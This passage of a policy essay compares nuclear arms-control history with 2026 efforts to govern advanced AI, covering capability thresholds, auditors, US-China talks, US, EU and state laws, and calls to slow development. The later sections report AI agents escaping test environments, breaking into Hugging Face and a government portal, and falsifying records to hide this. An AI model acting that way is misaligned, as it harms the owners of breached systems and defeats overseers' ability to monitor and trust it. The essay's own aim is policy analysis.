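Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by measuring what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Each company would stop at an agreed level until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thought this approach was much better than measuring compute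 alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but showed that loss does not reliably predict how capable the finished model will be. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
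|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly chosen rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong aims. He would combine checks including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

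Resident auditors would be the closest AI equivalent to IAEA inspectors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them the kind of access its own risk assessors have. The company has also published figures on how it divides its compute. This would be useful practice for a treaty, but a company that invites auditors can choose them and ask them to leave. A rival government would want inspectors whom Anthropic could not dismiss, and those inspectors would see much more than the American government might like.

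### Better monitoring and more exposed secrets

Daley argues that AI makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security unstable, because better analysis helps inspectors both detect cheating and infer secrets from harmless-looking records. Regular totals of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's data centres are. Even a narrow report could show when the next model is due if it is combined with satellite images, hiring notices and published research. A government also has to consider what future AI might discover in records that its rival collects today.

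In Daley's account, a government that fears exposing its secrets will restrict what it hands over. Its rival then becomes less certain that it is complying, and treaty opponents in the rival's legislature use that uncertainty to demand more thorough inspections. Those inspections would expose more secrets, so the first government becomes even more cautious. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement less likely.

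The warning is plausible, but Daley has no example of it happening with AI, and some examples from nuclear history suggest the opposite. Better satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors on the ground. In the 1963 example, instruments that ruled out more earthquakes would have reduced the number of visits needed. Whether new technology helps seems to depend on whether engineers can let inspectors check what the treaty limits without revealing anything else, as New START's covers did for warheads.

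Daley calls this separation "filterability" and wants governments to test for it before they negotiate. Specialists would try to extract secrets from the proposed reports, and the inspected country could check what monitors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has tried this against a hostile government's intelligence service. Daley's precedent for joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed methods for detecting nuclear tests years before the comprehensive ban of 1996. The group's work took two decades. If algorithms improved sixfold every year, no threshold could keep up with them for that long, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that start without waiting for a treaty.

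### The case against copying nuclear controls

Horowitz and Kahn, specialists in military technology, think the effort is misdirected. They regard the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They think enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition but chips don't, because Chinese companies may learn to make chips, smugglers already move them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. AI is also useful throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Finally, even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

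They are right that chips are a temporary point of control, and efficiency figures published since they wrote have strengthened their argument. Their account of uranium is less convincing. Uranium ore is fairly common, as General Groves's failure to corner the supply showed. The main obstacle has been the industrial skill needed to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which other countries acquired one after another. Nuclear controls also delayed the spread of the technology, for some countries by decades. A reader who had worked on nonproliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s made a related objection in a comment on the article, noting that nine countries now have the supposedly controllable weapon.

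Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, making it more like nuclear weapons. They consider this unproven and prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for widely used technologies. Such bodies could do a lot for ordinary AI products. But a limit on superintelligence would have to withstand countries that gain by secretly breaking it. Aviation standards seldom face this problem, because airlines and governments generally want aircraft to be safe.

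A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, argues that the analogy makes nuclear governance look more successful than it was. It says AI will be harder to govern because its components are harder to track and private companies build it faster than governments can regulate it. Participants at an expert workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) also contrasted state development of nuclear weapons with private development of AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), published by War on the Rocks, adds that a chief executive can decide to release a powerful model to the public, a decision with no nuclear equivalent.

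Private ownership is a matter of law, however, and governments can change it. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, asks why governments allow companies to build something that their own leaders compare to weapons material. He wants controls like those on nuclear technology. Private firms already run nuclear power stations in the United States under close inspection, so private ownership need not prevent inspection.

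The *Foreign Affairs* article also argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had escaped test environments and reached the internet without permission. The article describes these incidents as too ambiguous and too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure, but Daalder treats the first of them as reason enough to act. Nuclear fallout is also a relevant comparison. Hiroshima did not produce an agreement in 1946, and the 1963 test ban owed more to public anger about fallout than to Hiroshima. Fallout was a much smaller harm, but people could find it in their children's milk.

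## What governments have done about advanced AI

Governments' policies on advanced AI up to December 2026 are more direct evidence than any analogy, though they cover only a few years. It helps to compare these measures by whether they bind anybody, whether outsiders can check compliance, and whether they limit what AI systems can do or only require people to share information. New START bound the United States and Russia, let them check each other and capped their weapons, at least while its inspections lasted. No government has yet adopted a measure that does all this to its own leading AI developers. American chip export controls come closest, but they limit China's developers.

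### The US-China dialogue

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) points out that China had never said this before.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The dialogue's name therefore doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over systems far beyond human ability. Xinhua's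 *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's announcement, still called it a dialogue on AI.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks between Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* adds that he wanted to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

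The AI incident channel between the US and China resembles the hotline of 1963, but the two governments have not yet agreed on what they would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that they might report an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first need a law requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. These details matter because even a proper notice can fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's did before its 1995 rocket launch. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue that officials should get used to speaking to each other before an emergency.

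Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

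This is a limit on how governments use AI rather than on what they possess, the kind of limit that Vaynman and Volpe considered most realistic. But it would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves every recommendation from a machine within seconds looks the same from outside as one who considers each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

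### Declarations by larger groups

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026 gave more attention to investment.

Governments took up AI safety again in November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments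 to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so a slow negotiation could delay domestic rules too.

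China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. China wants the UN at the centre. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he has also said that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. Any agreement that matters will need both countries, so a bilateral deal looks more likely than a UN framework.

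### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing because he thought the order might harm American competitiveness. He signed a similar order on 2 June, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signed order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web, the earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing. But Tech Policy Press reports that the draft was also voluntary and that both texts expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing system.

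Ten days later the government acted without one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter restricting exports of its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic had shared Mythos only with selected partners, and had released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, the government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 reveal weaknesses in websites. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, which could have included Anthropic's own staff, so Anthropic cut off access for all users to be sure of complying.

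The shutdown lasted 19 days. OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a limited group for two weeks before making it widely available. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. For decades, the US government has published the technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its own testing methods secret, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. The White House, however, has kept its AI framework secret, including the criteria for which models it covers.

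Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, regards the result as licensing in practice. The legal scholar Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on presidential discretion and avoiding the ordinary rulemaking process.

The episode is strong evidence that governments can control private AI companies. One letter took two of the world's most capable models off the market. But the letter worked partly because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a similar letter could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

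The order and the letter also concerned public release. A misaligned system could do harm before a 30-day review began, while its developer was still training it or using it privately.

### State, European and Chinese laws

American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

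These laws bind companies, but they mostly require disclosure. A company could publish a plan, follow it and still build a system it could not control. The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, one with revenue of $500 million.

Another weakness of California's law is that some of its duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. Falling compute requirements are therefore already a problem for an existing law, as they would be for a treaty.

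The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered a "minimally burdensome" national policy meant to achieve "global AI dominance", and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among those the task force might target. By June the department had joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

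The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers over developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce serious dangers, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market, but it can't stop a company from training the model in another country. The Commission has also been loosening other parts of the Act. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

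Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and submit them to security assessments that focus heavily on political content. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay shows that this fear has reached official circles, but it is not evidence that China would accept inspectors.

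| Measure | Does it bind? | Can outsiders check it? | What does it limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | Nothing; shares information |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military AI | No | No | Military use |
| Paris Call | No | Partly, through outside testing | Nothing; shares information |
| Manchester Compact and UN framework | Proposals only | Both would include independent checks | Undecided |
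| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No; the criteria are secret | Release, if the company cooperates |
| US export order on Anthropic's models | Yes, for 19 days | Yes; users lost access | Use of two models |
| California and New York laws | Yes; New York's from 2027 | Partly, through published plans and reports | Nothing; shares information |
| Illinois law | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, through audits from 2028 | Nothing; shares information |
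| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly; the Commission can test models | Sale in the EU |
| US chip controls | Yes | Partly; smugglers evade them | China's computing power |

### The same governments promote AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses government laboratories and data to build AI for science. In his order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The European Union announced in February 2025 that it would raise €200 billion for AI investment, and France announced €109 billion of mostly private money at the same time. Companies provide most of the money for advanced AI, but governments help them with land, electricity and contracts.

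Military programmes are growing too. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that five days after Xi left Washington in September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd also quotes Trump as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins".

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting the same chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires licences for much of this renting. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent any of these chips. Bessent considered the controls compatible with the talks. According to The Straits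 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones.

Chip controls are the most forceful limit on AI capability that any government has imposed. They may gain time if they prevent a close race, but they do nothing to slow whoever is ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls to a belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will win a lasting advantage. If American leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to hold back China and almost none to hold back their own companies.

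Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

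The Commerce Department had treated Anthropic's models as too dangerous for foreigners, and the Pentagon considered the company's own restrictions dangerous. Both departments wanted the government to decide who used the technology and how. Officials in 1945 took a similar view when Manhattan Project scientists wanted a say over the bomb.

### Whether the nuclear bargains have reappeared

Nuclear treaties sometimes added to arsenals. Presidents promised new weapons to win votes, designers turned to weapons that a treaty did not count, governments built weapons to use as bargaining chips, and suppliers shared civil nuclear technology as a reward for restraint. Not all of this has happened with AI.

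No treaty on AI has reached a legislature, so nobody has yet offered new AI programmes in exchange for votes to ratify one. The closest parallel is a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would create national AI rules and temporarily override some state laws. If it passed in that form, the concession made for federal rules would be weaker state rules, rather than new weapons as with nuclear treaties.

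Companies have clearly shifted to what the rules don't cover. American controls covered chips shipped to China, so Chinese companies rented chips abroad. The controls also gave them more reason to buy Chinese chips and make their algorithms more efficient. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still legally buy, because it was developing its own. But China began trying to make its own advanced chips years before the controls, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that losing access to American chips would hurt. The controls have probably changed how Chinese developers work more than they have improved their abilities.

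There is little sign that governments are building AI systems to trade away. An AI system is useful for bargaining only if its owner would give it up, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that he would not. Computer chips are easier to trade. The United States lets China buy some under licence, and the same negotiators have both AI and trade on their agenda. But if America sold more chips in exchange for trade concessions, it would add to China's AI capability without securing any restraint on AI.

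Governments share AI technology as a reward, much as they shared reactors under Atoms for Peace. In 2025 the United States approved large chip sales to the Gulf states, which promised to keep the chips away from China, and started a programme to export complete American AI systems to friendly countries. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a democratic coalition that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, an idea that The Decoder, a technology news site, described as Cold War logic. The United States asked countries that received reactors to give up nuclear weapons, but it asks those that receive AI technology to take its side, without limiting the systems they may train.

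Companies and governments have so far expanded AI with very few limits. The bargains that helped to expand nuclear arsenals are mostly missing because governments have agreed to so little restraint that nobody has needed compensation for it. If serious talks on limits began, legislators and generals would have the same reasons as in 1963 or 1972 to ask for something in return.

### Developers who warn and build

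Several heads of AI companies warn about the technology they are building, as Szilard did in 1939. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the transparency laws and chip controls he had supported were "not enough". He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

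Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

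He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the idea. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives.

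Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept every company in its place would suit it. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it applies better to some parts of the plan than to others. Agreed limits might protect Anthropic's lead, but letting outsiders watch its work exposes the company to embarrassment even if no other company does the same. Amodei also asked governments to require his rivals to accept outside evaluators too. He and Karpf therefore disagree less about whether governments should regulate than about what companies should do until they do.

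China is a more serious obstacle. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei would not let a slowdown help China overtake the United States. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, so that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. But these controls also give China a reason to distrust the invitation to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Baruch Plan of 1946 had the same difficulty, because it asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States was ahead.

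Trump rejected a slowdown as well. Alberto compares the frightened companies and confident governments to Oppenheimer and Truman. The comparison partly fits, because warning a president gives an expert no power over him. But Amodei and Altman still decide what their companies train, whereas Oppenheimer had already handed over the bomb.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both continued to develop AI so far. OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks and then released it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic released new versions of its most advanced models eight weeks after Amodei's essay. This is consistent with his proposal, which never asked companies to stop training. But without a published measure of the pace he had in mind, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has slowed down.

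### The incidents of 2026 and what followed

The attack that alarmed Amodei took place during a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying records. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. Anthropic and other developers reported less serious escapes from test environments that year.

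These incidents are better evidence about misalignment than anything available when the debate began, because the agents pursued aims their makers had not intended and concealed that they were doing so. The incidents also gave governments real events to discuss, rather than only forecasts. Nobody was hurt, however, and the agents did not set out to escape human control permanently.

The policy that followed was mainly about reporting. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel within weeks. The signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts, and a bill in Congress would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some politicians asked for much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic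 member of Congress, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Governments responded to nuclear accidents in a similar order, setting up the hotline soon after the Cuban crisis and agreeing to limits on missiles nine years after that. Reporting is still useful because an inspector or legislator can't set a sensible limit without knowing what has gone wrong, but its value depends on how much the companies reveal.

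The evaluation group METR has had more access than most outsiders. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

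The public therefore has a reassuring conclusion, but the main support for it will disappear as models improve. In November METR also studied how fast Anthropic's models were advancing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore affects rival companies as well as rival governments.

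### Policy timetables and AI forecasts

The first test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect nearly seven years after that. Some forecasters think governments will have far less time to respond to advanced AI.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Its forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Hassabis, who has much better access to current systems and an interest in their success, expects human-level AI within two to three years.

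These forecasts could easily be wrong. The group's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single company, and even the author who had previously expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that have shifted so far in one direction could later shift back. But a timetable like that of the first test ban would be fast enough only if such AI arrived more than a decade later than forecast.

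Current plans are faster than that, but still slow compared with the forecasts. Guterres's framework would be ready in late 2027 if governments met his deadline, and Britain hopes to negotiate its compact that year. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028. None of the three would necessarily limit what a company may build.

Governments have not been unusually slow on AI by nuclear standards. ChatGPT brought AI to the public's attention in November 2022, and there is still no international limit on the technology. There was none on nuclear weapons four years after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union was about to test its first bomb. The United States acted faster at home, where Congress put nuclear technology under government control within a year. In 2026 the American government again acted faster at home than abroad. It stopped the use of two AI models with a letter, but its talks with China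 have produced an incident channel with no agreed threshold and a promise about military AI that neither side has put in writing.
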